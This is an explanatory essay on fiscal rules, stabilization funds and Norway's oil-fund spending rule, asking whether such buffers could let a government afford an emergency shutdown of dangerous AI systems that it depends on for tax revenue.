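# Fiscal rules and stabilization funds for volatile revenue, and whether they could pay for an emergency withdrawal of AI

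## Why governments separate their budgets from volatile revenue

Many governments draw a large share of their income from a single commodity such as oil, natural gas or copper. The price of a commodity can fall by a third or more within a year, while the salaries, pensions and interest that the income pays for stay the same. For decades, finance ministries have protected budgets from these swings with standing limits on what the state may spend or borrow, and with public funds that take in money in good years and release it in bad ones. These tools have lately become relevant to tax revenue from the AI boom, which South Korea, California and Ireland now collect. A government that relies on such revenue might one day have to decide whether to switch off AI systems that had turned out to be dangerous.

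### Rents and why they swing

Suppose an oil field can produce for $30 a barrel and the world price is $80. The remaining $50 is a rent, or income well above what it takes to keep an activity going. Rents arise where something valuable is scarce, such as oil that can be extracted cheaply or an advanced chip that very few firms can make. Governments find rents attractive to tax because the owner will usually keep producing even after giving up most of the rent. The Dutch state's share of the income from part of the gas in Groningen, a northern province, reached 95 percent, according to *Groningers before Gas* (2023), by the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen.

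A rent changes by a larger percentage than the price does. If the price in this invented example drops by a third, from $80 to about $53, the cost is still $30, so the rent falls from $50 to about $23, a loss of more than half. The average price of oil did fall by a third in 2009, according to *Fiscal Rules and Resource Funds in Nonrenewable Resource Exporting Countries* (Ossowski 2013), a review for the Inter-American Development Bank.

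Forecasting is of limited help. Ossowski cites two statistical studies which found that oil prices behave roughly like a random walk, meaning that the best guess for next year's price is today's price and that prices do not return to a long-run average. Economists have not settled this question, but if the finding is right, a finance minister cannot tell from past prices whether a boom will last. Deposits also run out, or lose their market when a better substitute appears. Ossowski therefore treats resource revenue as closer to financing than to ordinary income, since the state is exchanging an asset in the ground for cash.

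### What the swings do

Governments tend to turn revenue from a boom into permanent spending. A new benefit or a larger payroll is hard to cut because the people who receive it organize to keep it. Ossowski reports estimates that spending in some oil-exporting countries rose by 0.9 percent or more for every 1 percent rise in revenue between 2003 and 2008, when oil prices were climbing. *Dutch Disease*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) explainer by Ebrahimzadeh (2017), describes how the Dutch government spent part of its gas windfall on a very generous welfare system and found it politically impossible to reverse when gas income fell.

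In a slump, a government that has spent its boom revenue and cannot borrow has to cut spending quickly. Quick cuts fall on whatever is easiest to stop, which is often not what is least useful, and they reduce demand in an economy that is already shrinking. Economists call spending procyclical when it rises in booms and falls in slumps, which makes both more extreme. Most of the 31 oil exporters in one sample that Ossowski discusses behaved procyclically during the boom, and many did so again in 2009. Poor countries did worst on average.

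Spending the revenue from an export boom at home can also hurt the country's other exporters. The standard account, published by Max Corden and Peter Neary in 1982, divides an economy into a booming export sector, a lagging export sector (typically manufacturing or farming) and a sector that serves only local customers, such as shops and builders. When the government or the oil company converts its foreign earnings into local currency and spends them at home, the currency strengthens or local prices rise. Either way, the lagging sector's goods become more expensive to foreign buyers, which is called the spending effect. Workers and capital also move toward the booming sector and toward the shops and builders that profit from it, which shrinks the lagging sector further. Corden and Neary call this the resource movement effect. The two effects together are known as Dutch disease, after the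 stronger guilder that followed gas discoveries in the Netherlands.

It is debatable whether Dutch disease deserves to be called a disease. According to an estimate in a VoxEU column, manufacturing and agriculture together were smaller in resource-rich countries between 1975 and 2005 than the norm for comparable economies, by around 15 percent of GDP. That is a large gap, but a country with permanent new wealth may sensibly make fewer things for export and buy more from abroad. Ebrahimzadeh warns that the transition is painful and that a country that leaves manufacturing may lose skills people learn only by doing the work. If the wealth then turns out to be temporary, the factories may not come back. The broader claim that resource-rich countries do worse than others in the long run is called the resource curse, which Krugman describes as a "familiar though controversial proposition".

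### Rules and funds

A fiscal rule is a standing numerical limit on a government's spending, deficit or debt, such as Mexico's limit on its overall budget deficit. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office counts five countries with formal rules in the early 1980s and about 120 economies at the end of 2024. These counts include rules that governments may not follow, since the IMF's *Fiscal Rules Dataset* records the arrangements on paper, not compliance with them.

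How well a fiscal rule restrains a state with volatile income depends largely on which balance it limits. A cap on the overall deficit does little in a boom, because rising revenue eliminates the deficit and spending can grow a long way without breaking the rule. Alberta and Mexico both had rules of this type, and both let spending rise with oil income. Some countries, such as Timor-Leste, therefore limit the non-oil deficit, which is the gap between spending and revenue from sources other than oil and gas. Others limit the structural balance, which is what the budget balance would be if the economy and key prices were at their long-run levels. Chile's copper rule does this by using a reference price, an estimate of the long-run copper price, instead of the current price to calculate how much the government may spend.

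Most fiscal rules need some provision for disaster, such as an escape clause that lets a government suspend the rule in stated emergencies. The European Union and the United Kingdom both did this in the COVID-19 pandemic. According to an IMF article that the chamber of commerce EACCNY republished, nearly 40 percent of economies with fiscal rules used escape clauses during the pandemic, compared with 5 percent in the global financial crisis, when many rules did not yet contain one. An escape clause allows a government to run a deficit, but the money still has to come from lenders or savings.

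A stabilization fund saves revenue in good years and pays it out in bad ones to keep spending steady. Until 2008, Russia's stabilization fund took in oil revenue according to a trigger price set in advance. A savings fund is meant to last, and in principle the state spends only the investment return. Kuwait's Reserve Fund for Future Generations, which receives 10 percent of total budget revenue, is a savings fund. Norway's fund is used both to steady spending and to save for the long term.

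A stabilization fund is an account and a fiscal rule is a limit, so a government can have one without the other. By Ossowski's count, about two-thirds of the 31 oil exporters have or have had a fund, about a third a rule or a looser guideline, and only a quarter both. Kuwait has had a fund without a rule. Indonesia has limited its deficit and does not appear on his list of countries with oil funds. A fund alone does not stop a government from spending, because the government can borrow as much as it deposits. Algeria did something close to this between 2000 and 2005, when it issued debt while making deposits. A rule alone may hold down spending during a boom, but the government will have nothing to draw on afterward unless it puts the surplus somewhere safe, either in a fund or toward lower debt.

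### The worry about AI revenue

AI-derived revenue is public income from taxes on AI and chip firms, taxes on their staff and shareholders, and returns on AI shares that the public holds. Several proposals would increase it. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, payable in shares to a public fund, as Fortune (2026) reported. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points to Norway's petroleum fund as evidence that a state can turn concentrated rents into public wealth. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends an AI tax partly as a steady source of money for AI regulators. But a regulator funded this way would lose that money if it ordered the industry to stop.

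An emergency withdrawal of AI is a rapid, government-ordered suspension of widely used systems because they are judged dangerous. If a government relies on revenue from AI, a withdrawal would leave a gap in its budget, which gives it a reason not to order one.

This argument has no single source. The closest earlier work is on rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*. As AI systems do more of the work, they argue, states will collect less of their revenue from citizens' labor and rely more on AI systems and their profits, which removes one of the pressures that have kept states responsive to people. Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar case in *The Intelligence Curse*, where a sign of the curse would be a tax system that comes to resemble an oil state's.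 Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

Both works are about whether states will keep caring for their citizens, and neither claims that a treasury would resist a shutdown. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) comes closer, warning that the cost of pressing the off switch becomes prohibitive once halting AI "would cut off the source of our livelihoods", but it is about the whole economy, not just the government's budget. The worry that a treasury would resist combines these two arguments. It is plausible, but no one has yet observed a government facing that choice.

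Concern for the budget influenced how the Dutch government responded to earthquakes caused by gas extraction at Groningen. In January 2013 the mining regulator published an alarming opinion about the danger, but production rose that year. For 2014 the economics minister proposed a cap of 40 billion cubic metres. The finance minister pressed for more, writing to him that even a gradual reduction was "an enormous loss for the budget", and the cabinet settled on 42.5 billion, against the regulator's advice. The government did not decide to end extraction altogether until 2018, after the state's yearly gas revenue had fallen from 15.3 billion euros in 2013 to 3.2 billion in 2017. The Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen concluded that by then financial arguments still weighed heavily but no longer decided the matter.

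The case supports only a cautious conclusion. The economy had improved by 2018, which also made the loss easier to bear, and the oil companies lobbied against cuts throughout the period. Still, the ministers' own correspondence shows that the budget influenced a decision about safety, which is better evidence than timing alone. Unlike an emergency withdrawal of AI, the Dutch cuts could be made in steps over several years, and each one made the next cheaper for the treasury.

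*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, casts doubt on the premise that AI will bring governments a windfall. Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits, so when AI replaces a worker, income shifts from wages to profits, which are taxed less, and total revenue may fall even as the economy grows. Governments could still depend on AI revenue, because it could make up most of a smaller total.

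### What a buffer is for

A buffer is money that the state sets aside in assets it can sell, so that it can keep paying pensions, salaries and interest after AI-derived revenue stops. The hope is that ministers could then weigh the danger of an AI system against its usefulness without worrying about next month's payroll.

A stabilization fund would have a narrow role in an emergency withdrawal of AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organization may keep the legal authority and the physical means to stop a system and still find it very hard to do so, because finance, logistics or medicine has no workable alternative. The remedies it lists are independent fallback systems, people who still know how to do the work, and tested procedures for the changeover. Money might pay for some of these in advance, but it cannot produce them once the withdrawal begins. Ample reserves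 also would not change the minds of voters who own AI shares through a public fund. A commentary in Tech Policy Press suggests that giving the public a stake could give AI firms political cover.

How much a buffer can help also depends on why revenue fell. The mildest case is a temporary fall in prices. For example, too many chip factories might open at once, leading to two years of lower prices. Firms would keep using AI, and profits and tax receipts would dip and later recover. Stabilization funds are designed for this case. The main difficulty, which oil exporters also face, is that nobody can be sure at the time that the fall is temporary.

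In a market crash, investors decide that AI companies are worth far less than they had thought. AI systems keep running, but taxes on profits, share sales and stock-based pay shrink, and any AI shares in the state's own fund lose value at the same time. Receipts may recover without returning to their peak, because part of the peak was windfall revenue, meaning tax receipts above their long-term trend.

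A deliberate shutdown differs from both. The revenue stops on a date the government chooses, and market forces don't bring it back. Companies that had built their business on AI also earn less and pay less tax, so the government loses more than the revenue it drew directly from AI. The loss may also be permanent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes an "Off Switch", a set of technical, legal and institutional arrangements for halting dangerous AI worldwide, possibly for decades. There is a precedent for permanent closure in the Netherlands, where the senate approved a law in April 2024 to close the Groningen gas field for good, with huge reserves still in the ground (Reuters, 2024). A fund designed to cover two bad years would run out in such a case. The state would need either a fund large enough for its investment returns to replace the lost income, or a plan to raise other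 taxes and cut spending before the fund ran out.

A price fall or a crash happens whether or not the government has saved, but an AI shutdown happens only if someone orders it. A shutdown fund, unlike an oil fund, must therefore also be judged on whether having the money would make ministers more willing to give the order.

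## What economic models say about how much to save and when to spend

A government that wants a buffer must decide every year how much of its volatile revenue to spend and how much to save. Economists have proposed several rules for this, which differ in how much a government has to know about the future to follow them and in how they divide the money between people living now and people living later.

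### Four spending rules

In the formulas below, R is this year's revenue from the volatile source, A is the money already in the fund, and r is the fund's real (after-inflation) return. Each formula gives the amount the government may spend on top of its ordinary tax revenue.

The simplest rule is to spend revenue as it comes:

*spending = R*

If a government saves nothing, its spending rises and falls with revenue. Basdevant, Hooley and Imamoglu (2021), in *How to Design a Fiscal Strategy in a Resource-Rich Country*, a guide for finance ministries, call this approach highly procyclical. Its one advantage is that it requires no forecast.

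A government can instead spend a fixed reference level, R*, and save the rest:

*spending = R\*, deposit = R − R\**

When revenue falls below the reference level, the government draws on the fund. It may base that level on a reference price, as in Chile's copper rule, or on an average of past revenue. Setting the level too high drains the fund even in ordinary years, while setting it too low builds up money that people could have used.

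The permanent income rule takes in future revenue as well, including revenue from resources still in the ground:

*spending = r × (A + V), where V = R₁/(1+r) + R₂/(1+r)² + …*

Here V is the present value of all the revenue still to come, with R₁ arriving in a year, R₂ in two years and so on. Later revenue counts for less because it earns no return until it arrives. If the state has debts, it subtracts them from A. A footballer who expects ten years of high pay uses similar reasoning to set a standard of living that will last into old age. As oil leaves the ground, V shrinks, but the fund grows by the same amount, so total wealth and spending stay level.

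If the population is growing, level spending means less for each person every year, so a government may want its spending to grow too. Basdevant and colleagues therefore subtract a growth rate from the return. With wealth of 1,000 and a real return of 3 percent, a government could spend 30 a year forever. If it wanted spending to grow by 1 percent a year to keep up with population, it could spend only 20 at first and would have to reinvest the other 10.

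The most cautious rule, known as bird in hand, counts only money already in the bank:

*spending = r × A*

Norway's 3 percent guideline is the best-known example. Van der Ploeg and Venables (2010) point out in *Harnessing Windfall Revenues* that the guideline is equivalent to the permanent income rule for a government that counts a windfall as wealth only once it has banked it.

Permanent income is the most appealing of the four in theory, but V is very hard to estimate. Eyraud, Gbohoui and Medas (2023), in *A New Fiscal Framework for Resource-Rich Countries*, explain that long-range price forecasts tend to follow today's price. In a boom, forecasters raise their estimates, V goes up, and the government concludes that it can afford to spend more. When the price falls, it has to cut back, so a rule meant to smooth spending can make it swing. The rule also lets a government borrow against oil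 it has not yet sold, which leaves it with high debts if the oil turns out to be worth less. After the price collapse of 2014 and 2015, low-income countries had to make painful cuts to spending that had looked sustainable at boom prices.

Bird in hand avoids the forecasting problem, but people who are alive while the revenue is flowing get very little of it. That is a serious objection in a poor country, where later generations will probably be richer. Van der Ploeg and Venables modelled a country that is short of capital and pays a higher interest rate the more it owes. The best policy in their model is to spend more on the present generation than the permanent income rule allows, and to use the savings to pay off debt and invest at home. A foreign fund makes sense only if the windfall is large relative to the country's debt.

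Their model leaves out uncertainty about revenue, which is the main reason for having a stabilization fund. Spending early also works best if public investment is productive, which it often isn't. According to an IMF estimate that Basdevant and colleagues cite, only half of the increase in government investment in emerging and developing economies between 1980 and 2012 became productive capital. The case for spending early is weaker in rich countries, which can borrow cheaply and already have most of the roads and schools they need.

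### One windfall under different rules

Suppose a government receives 100 a year for five years, 200 a year for the next three, and nothing after that, for a total of 1,100. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out ordinary taxes.

If the government spends the revenue as it arrives, spending doubles in year 6 and falls to zero in year 9, with nothing saved. If it spends a reference level of 100 a year, it saves 100 in each of the three good years. Ignoring interest, that 300 pays for three more years at that level, and then spending falls to zero. If it follows the bird-in-hand rule, it saves all the revenue and spends only the interest, so it has saved 1,100 by the end of year 8. At a real return of 3 percent, the fund then pays 33 a year indefinitely.

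The table adds the permanent income rule for comparison.

| Rule | Years 1–5 | Years 6–8 | Years 9–11 | Year 12 on | Fund after year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend as it comes | 100 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference level of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| Permanent income | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 946 |
| Bird in hand | 0, rising to 12 | 15, rising to 27 | 33 | 33 | 1,100 |

The permanent income rule produces the smoothest spending path, but the government could follow it only if it knew in year 1 that its revenue would double in year 6 and stop after year 8.

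The reference-level rule looks sound until year 9. The reference level matched what the state had earned for five years, and the fund could have covered a slump that halved revenue for six years. The rule fails because the revenue ended, and a fund sized for temporary drops can then only postpone spending cuts. Saving more helps, but even the government that banked every payment can afford only a third of the old spending level. To spend 100 a year forever at a 3 percent return, it would need a fund of about 3,300, three times all the revenue it ever received.

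The methods economists use to size real buffers also assume that revenue rises and falls. Eyraud and colleagues consider a large oil exporter whose oil revenue is about 30 percent of GDP. They simulate oil prices over five years and find that the country would need net savings worth about three years of oil revenue, or roughly 90 percent of GDP, for the fund's returns to cover half of the lost revenue in all but the worst 10 percent of cases. Spending cuts or other taxes would have to cover the other half. The fund is very large, but the losses it insures against are moderate. In the second year of the bad scenario, oil sells for $63 a barrel instead of $80, a drop of about a fifth. If a loss is permanent, Eyraud and colleagues advise the government to cut spending and use the buffer to make the cuts gradual.

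### A simulation of fund designs

Landon and Smith (2015), in *Rule-Based Resource Revenue Stabilization Funds* (The Energy Journal), used simulations to compare how well different types of fund serve citizens when prices are unpredictable. They estimated how the real price of oil moved from year to year between 1972 and 2011, and used the result to generate 1,000 possible price paths, each a century long. On average, half of the simulated government's revenue came from oil, and the other half was steady. In one version the oil lasts forever, while in the other production starts to decline after 50 years and reaches zero after 100.

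They ran four types of fund on every path:

- With a moving average fund, the government deposits all its oil revenue and withdraws the average of the past several years' revenue.
- With a revenue band fund, it spends oil revenue as it comes unless the revenue moves too far from its recent average. It saves whatever is above the band and draws on the fund when revenue is below it.
- With a rainy day fund, it saves a fraction of oil revenue in above-average years. In below-average years it uses the fund to keep spending from dropping below a floor.
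- With a fixed deposit and withdrawal fund, it deposits the same share of oil revenue every year, d, and withdraws the same share of the fund, w. The part of its spending that depends on oil is then *(1 − d) × R + w × A*.

Landon and Smith scored each fund by the percentage of government spending a typical citizen would give up every year to have the fund instead of a government that spends revenue as it comes. A negative score means the citizen would be better off without the fund. The measure assumes that a cut in public services hurts more than an equal increase helps. Under their main assumption, a citizen would be as content with steady spending of 75 as with spending that alternated between 50 and 150, which averages 100.

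The best version of each fund raised welfare:

| Fund | Score if oil lasts | Score if oil runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deposit and withdrawal | 1.63 | 4.34 |
| Moving average | 1.47 | 4.20 |
| Revenue band | 1.46 | 4.33 |
| Rainy day | 1.37 | 3.36 |
| Perfect knowledge of future revenue | 5.31 | 8.11 |

The top three differ little, and choosing the wrong settings for a fund does far more damage than choosing the second-best type. If the oil lasts, a rainy day fund that saves 15 percent of oil revenue can score 1.37, but saving 25 percent scores below zero and saving 50 percent scores between −17 and −20. High saving rates score badly because of how Landon and Smith set the floor. A government that saves half its oil revenue in good years guarantees only half the average in bad years, so about half the money stays in the fund for a century, and citizens go without services for decades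 to build savings they hardly use.

A fund resembling Norway's, with a deposit rate of 100 percent and a withdrawal rate of 5 percent, has the same weakness. It scores −4.78 if the oil lasts and 1.14 if it runs out. These scores show that saving more is not always better, but they are weak evidence about Norway itself. Landon and Smith acknowledge that rapid depletion and an aging population may justify a larger fund there.

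The best fixed fund took in half of oil revenue each year and paid out 10 percent of its assets, or 5 percent if the oil was going to run out. It did well because the government withdraws more as the fund grows and less as it shrinks, which keeps the fund from growing too large or falling into debt. With steady revenue and a 3 percent return, the version that pays out 10 percent settles at just under seven times annual oil revenue, while the Norwegian-style version settles at more than 46 times.

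Most of the other designs lack this feedback. Landon and Smith also tested a government that always spends the true long-run average of its revenue, which is the reference-level rule with a perfect reference level. Its savings or debts exceeded five years of total government revenue in 39 percent of the simulations after 25 years, and in 73 percent after 50 years. Oil prices stay high or low for so long that even spending the correct average leads to unmanageable savings or debts. Moving average and revenue band funds developed the same problem more slowly, so their best versions needed a ban on borrowing and, for the moving average fund, a cap on assets. Landon and Smith suspect that this problem is one reason governments have abandoned so many real funds.

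The fixed fund came first in six of the 11 combinations of assumptions they tried and second in the other five. But an earlier simulation study by Maliszewski, which they cite, concluded that simple rules of this kind perform poorly. The results depend on prices returning to an average. In the estimated price equation, about half of a shock fades within three and a half years. If oil prices instead follow a random walk, as some of the studies in Ossowski's review found, a slump may never end and smoothing it is worth less.

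The simulation did not include revenue that stops overnight. Even when the oil runs out, production declines over 50 years. Under the best-performing design, the government in the earlier example would deposit half its revenue and withdraw 10 percent of the fund each year. Ignoring interest again, it would spend about 136 in year 8, 42 in year 9, when revenue stops, and a tenth less each year after that. The fund would hold 420 when revenue stops, more than the reference-level fund did, but the withdrawal rule would release the money too slowly to prevent a sudden cut. A government that feared an abrupt stop would need a separate withdrawal plan for it.

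### Why governments break their own rules

These models assume that governments follow the rules they adopt. About a quarter of resource-rich countries suspended their fiscal rules after commodity prices crashed in 2014, according to research that Eyraud and colleagues cite. Some of those rules were badly designed, but a well-designed rule can also fail if the people who control the budget gain from breaking it.

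Governments may fail to save a windfall because groups compete for the money. Tornell and Lane (1994), in *Are Windfalls a Curse?*, try to explain why the current account balance worsened in several countries after a temporary rise in export prices, when they should have been saving. They argue that the outcome depends on whether one authority or several groups control the budget. Lane and Tornell (1999), in *The Voracity Effect*, extend the idea to a country with weak legal and political institutions, where powerful groups can all draw on the same public wealth. In their model, a windfall leads these groups to take out more than the windfall alone would justify, which the paper calls the voracity effect, and growth falls.

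A simplified example shows how more money can leave a country worse off. Two groups share a public pot that earns 10 percent a year, and each can also move money into a private account that earns 4 percent. Money that one group leaves in the pot earns that group 10 percent minus whatever the other group takes. They reach a balance when each takes 6 percent of the pot a year, because money left there then earns each group 4 percent, the same as in a private account. Together they take 12 percent, so the pot shrinks by 2 percent a year.

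Now a boom raises the pot's return to 13 percent. Each group can take 9 percent before the other would rather move its money out. Together they take 18 percent, so the pot shrinks by 5 percent a year. The boom raised the return by 3 points but raised the amount the groups take by 6. Both groups would be better off if they both held back, but a group that holds back alone leaves more for its rival.

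Having more groups lessens this problem. In the example, four groups would together take 8 percent before the boom and 12 percent after it, because each has to allow for three rivals instead of one. Lane and Tornell likewise find that spreading power more widely leads to faster growth and a less procyclical response to windfalls. The model describes countries whose institutions are too weak to stop anyone from taking money, so it is a poor guide to a state whose finance ministry can refuse requests. But a milder version of the problem arises in any cabinet where each minister knows that unspent money will go to another department.

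Elections give leaders a different reason to spend early. A minister with an even chance of losing office has only an even chance of deciding how to spend what she saves, and her opponents may get the credit for it. A 3 percent return does little to make up for that risk. ODI's *Special fiscal institutions for resource rich developing economies* describes pressure on governments in such countries to spend soon to keep their support.

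A government can also get around a fund by borrowing, as Algeria did. Eyraud and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2014, Ghana put about $500 million of oil revenue into two funds and borrowed about $7 billion on international markets. The interest rate on the debt was around 5 percentage points higher than the return on the funds, so Ghana would have saved roughly $25 million a year by borrowing $500 million less and leaving the funds empty. Looking only at the funds would have been misleading, because Ghana's net financial assets (what it owned minus what it owed) were falling by billions.

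For this reason Eyraud and colleagues would set a minimum for net assets, which show whether a state has saved anything, rather than for the size of the fund. Kazakhstan adopted a related rule in 2016, which requires government debt and the foreign debt of state-linked companies to stay below the foreign assets of its oil fund. Holding some cash while in debt can still be sensible, because a state needs liquid assets to pay its immediate bills, and lenders charge commodity exporters more, or refuse to lend at all, just when prices collapse. Basdevant and colleagues usually set the target for a liquid buffer without subtracting debt, but would take debt into account where it is high.

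### Making the rules harder to break

Several reforms try to remove the opportunity or the motive to cheat, including having independent experts make the forecasts. Otherwise, a finance minister who wants to spend more can predict a higher oil price and still appear to follow the rule. Frankel (2018), in *How to Cope with Volatile Commodity Export Prices*, argues that protecting official forecasters from this optimism reduces procyclical spending, and cites Chile as proof that this can be done.

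Independent forecasters have no motive to exaggerate, but they still find the future hard to predict. Colombia had a consultative committee estimate how far its economy was from normal. According to Eyraud and colleagues, the committee overestimated the shortfall when oil prices collapsed and underestimated the excess during booms. As a result, the government consistently spent more than its long-run revenue could support.

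Legal hurdles address the competition between groups because they restrain everyone at once. The Natural Resource Governance Institute, a non-profit that advises resource-rich countries, recommends requiring a large parliamentary majority for major changes to a fiscal rule and seeking support from several parties. Cross-party support should also help with the problem of elections, because a leader has less to fear from saving if her likely successors have promised to save too. The institute suggests soft penalties for ordinary violations, such as a public hearing or an extra report, and harsher ones for attempts to get around the rule, including unauthorized borrowing, spending outside the budget and fraudulent statistics.

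Balanced-budget rules may work better when they are written into the constitution. Eyraud and colleagues cite a study by Asatryan and others which found that debt fell substantially after countries adopted constitutional rules, but not after they adopted rules in a weaker legal form, though countries that amend their constitutions to limit deficits may care more about debt to begin with. Constitutional rules are also harder to correct, and a reference price that was reasonable ten years ago may be badly wrong today. Eyraud and colleagues therefore recommend a review about every five years or after a large shock, following a procedure the government has set in advance.

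Hearings and reports deter a government only if voters care about the result, so the public has to regard the savings as its own. Basdevant and colleagues recommend expressing the goal as an amount per person, such as by telling people how much less the state will be able to spend on each of their children if it does not adjust now. An advantage of fixed deposit and withdrawal rates, according to Landon and Smith, is that voters can understand them and notice when a politician departs from them. But voters may also want the money sooner, and Landon and Smith expect a very large fund to lead to demands for higher payouts than the rule allows, particularly when the economy slows.

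## Norway's rule for spending oil wealth

Norway adopted its version of the bird-in-hand rule in 2001, and economists often hold the country up as a model for others with a windfall. Its savings are large. *Norway Selected Issues*, an IMF paper (Vargas 2025), puts the oil fund at about 490 percent of mainland GDP, the output of the economy without oil and gas, by 2024. It is less clear that the rule has kept the budget steady. One detailed study found that public spending followed the oil price more closely after 2001 than before.

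### How the money moves

The Norwegian state collects taxes from oil and gas companies and earns income from its own stakes in the industry. It pays all of this money, minus its petroleum costs, into the Government Pension Fund Global, which Norwegians call the oil fund. Parliament set the fund up in 1990, after the oil price crash of 1986 left the country with large deficits. Despite its name, the fund has no formal duty to pay pensions. It invests only abroad, which helps protect Norway's other exporters from Dutch disease.

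The government then draws up a budget as if the oil income did not exist. Spending exceeds ordinary tax revenue, and parliament transfers enough from the fund to cover the gap. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026* gives the amounts in the government's original proposal for that year:

| Flow in 2026 | Billion kroner (NOK) |
|---|---|
| Net petroleum income paid into the fund | 521.3 |
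| Spending, apart from petroleum | 2,164.5 |
| Revenue, apart from petroleum | 1,712.2 |
| Non-oil deficit, covered by a transfer from the fund | 452.2 |
| Petroleum income left in the fund | 69.1 |

The fund also keeps its interest and dividends, which the ministry put at NOK 461 billion.

The transfer from the fund covers the whole deficit, so the government has little reason to borrow while it saves, as Ghana did. To spend more, it has to withdraw more from the fund, and the public can see the withdrawal.

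The spending rule limits the structural non-oil deficit, not the transfer itself. To calculate it, the ministry removes the effects of booms, slumps and one-off events from the non-oil deficit. This prevents ministers from spending more just because tax revenue is temporarily high. The corrections were unusually large in 2026, when a change in how employers hand over income tax brought an extra payment into that year and made the deficit look smaller. Removing this payment and some smaller items raised the deficit from NOK 452.2 billion to NOK 579.4 billion.

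Over time, the structural deficit is supposed to match the fund's expected real return. The government estimated that return at 4 percent in 2001 and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. Economists at NHH, the Norwegian School of Economics, contributed research and advice to the change, according to NHH's *When Norway rewrote the fiscal rule* (2025).

The rule makes each year's spending depend much less on that year's oil income. The ministry expected net petroleum income to fall by about NOK 142 billion between 2025 and 2026. If the government spent oil revenue as it arrived, it would have had to make up the whole amount. Under the 3 percent rule, putting NOK 142 billion less into the fund reduces the spending it can support by only about NOK 4 billion a year.

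### A guideline without the force of law

The government announced the rule in a 2001 white paper, and it remains a political guideline. No law sets the percentage, so a parliamentary majority could pass a budget that used 5 percent of the fund without amending any statute or seeking a court's approval. In the study by Asatryan and others, rules with so little legal weight did not reduce debt.

The guideline is also flexible enough that Norway does not need a separate escape clause. The government may spend more than the expected return in a slump and should spend less in a boom. If the fund's value changes sharply, the government should adjust spending gradually over several years, so that a bad year on the stock market does not force sudden cuts to services such as hospitals.

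If governments use this flexibility to spend more than 3 percent of the fund in bad years and spend exactly 3 percent in all the others, the average will be above 3 percent. The ministry has therefore estimated that spending should be about 2.7 percent in normal times. Vargas lists the reasons for the margin: financial crises can reduce the fund's value, spending is hard to cut in a downturn, and governments are slow to withdraw emergency measures after a crisis.

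Unge Høyre, the youth wing of the Conservative Party, argues in the policy statement *Gjenopprett oljefondets funksjon* (2025) that the state no longer follows the rule in good times, when it should spend less. The group says this raises inflation and interest rates in booms and leaves too little room to act in slumps.

### The record since 2001

Governments spent more than 4 percent of the fund in the first years, when falling share prices had left it smaller than planned. They did so again in 2009 to support the economy during the financial crisis, and in the 2020 pandemic they spent well above the new 3 percent level. In most other years they have spent less than the expected return.

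| Period | Expected real return | Structural non-oil deficit as a share of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| First years after 2001 | 4% | Above 4% |
| 2009 (financial crisis) | 4% | Above 4% |
| 2011–2016 | 4% | Below 4% |
| 2020 (pandemic) | 3% | Above 3% |
| 2024 | 3% | 2.6% |
| 2025 | 3% | 2.6% |
| 2026 (estimate, May 2026) | 3% | 2.7% |
| 2027 (proposal, October 2026) | 3% | 2.7% |

The percentage can change without any decision about spending. Parliament's 2026 budget used 2.8 percent of the fund. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Key figures in the Revised National Budget 2026* (2026) lowered the figure to 2.7 percent, although planned spending of fund money fell by only NOK 4.9 billion, or less than 1 percent. The Norwegian Government's *Revidert nasjonalbudsjett 2026* (2026) explains that the fund started the year with a higher value than officials had assumed the previous autumn.

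Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reported on October 7 that the government proposed to spend NOK 608.4 billion of fund money in 2027. That is 2.7 percent of the fund and, after adjusting for inflation, NOK 4.9 billion more than in 2026. The government judged that the budget would neither stimulate the economy nor slow it down.

The governing Labour Party then had to negotiate with its partners in parliament, and the deal they announced on November 25 added NOK 7.4 billion. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) lists the agreed measures, including more money for hospitals, cheaper diesel and kindergarten places, a monthly public transport pass for 499 kroner in every county, and 75 percent cover for necessary dental care for people over 75. The parties' own text, *Budsjettavtale om statsbudsjettet for 2027* (2026), shows about NOK 10.9 billion of extra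 spending and NOK 3.4 billion of savings, and the fund pays the difference.

If NOK 608.4 billion is 2.7 percent of the fund, the fund is worth roughly NOK 22,500 billion, and another NOK 7.4 billion raises the share by only about 0.03 percentage points. The parties could add a new dental benefit, which later governments will find hard to take away, and still report a figure that rounds to 2.7 percent. When a fund is this large, the percentage does little to restrain yearly budget bargaining.

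### A small share of a growing fund

The percentages are low partly because the fund grew so much. When Norway adopted the rule, the fund was worth about 20 percent of GDP, according to *Commodity prices and fiscal policy design* (Bjørnland and Thorsrud, 2016). Officials assumed that oil would stay at around NOK 200 a barrel. By 2011 it cost more than NOK 600, and by 2013 the fund was worth over 180 percent of GDP.

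Spending 4 percent of the fund would have meant 0.8 percent of GDP at the start and 7.2 percent in 2013, so a government could follow the same rule throughout and end up spending nine times as much relative to the economy. The fund kept growing after the percentage fell to 3, and 3 percent of the fund at its 2024 size would be nearly 15 percent of mainland GDP.

Governments have used much of this room. In mid-2025 Vargas expected the structural non-oil deficit to reach about 13 percent of mainland GDP that year, nearly three times its level in 2010. The ministry's later figure for 2025 is 11.6 percent, partly because statisticians have since raised their estimate of GDP. The Liberal Party has argued that the rule no longer really limits spending, because using 3 percent of such a large fund would be irresponsible. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Venstre vil ha strengere handlingsregel* describes the party's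 proposal to limit withdrawals to 2.5 percent of the fund and to a quarter of state spending.

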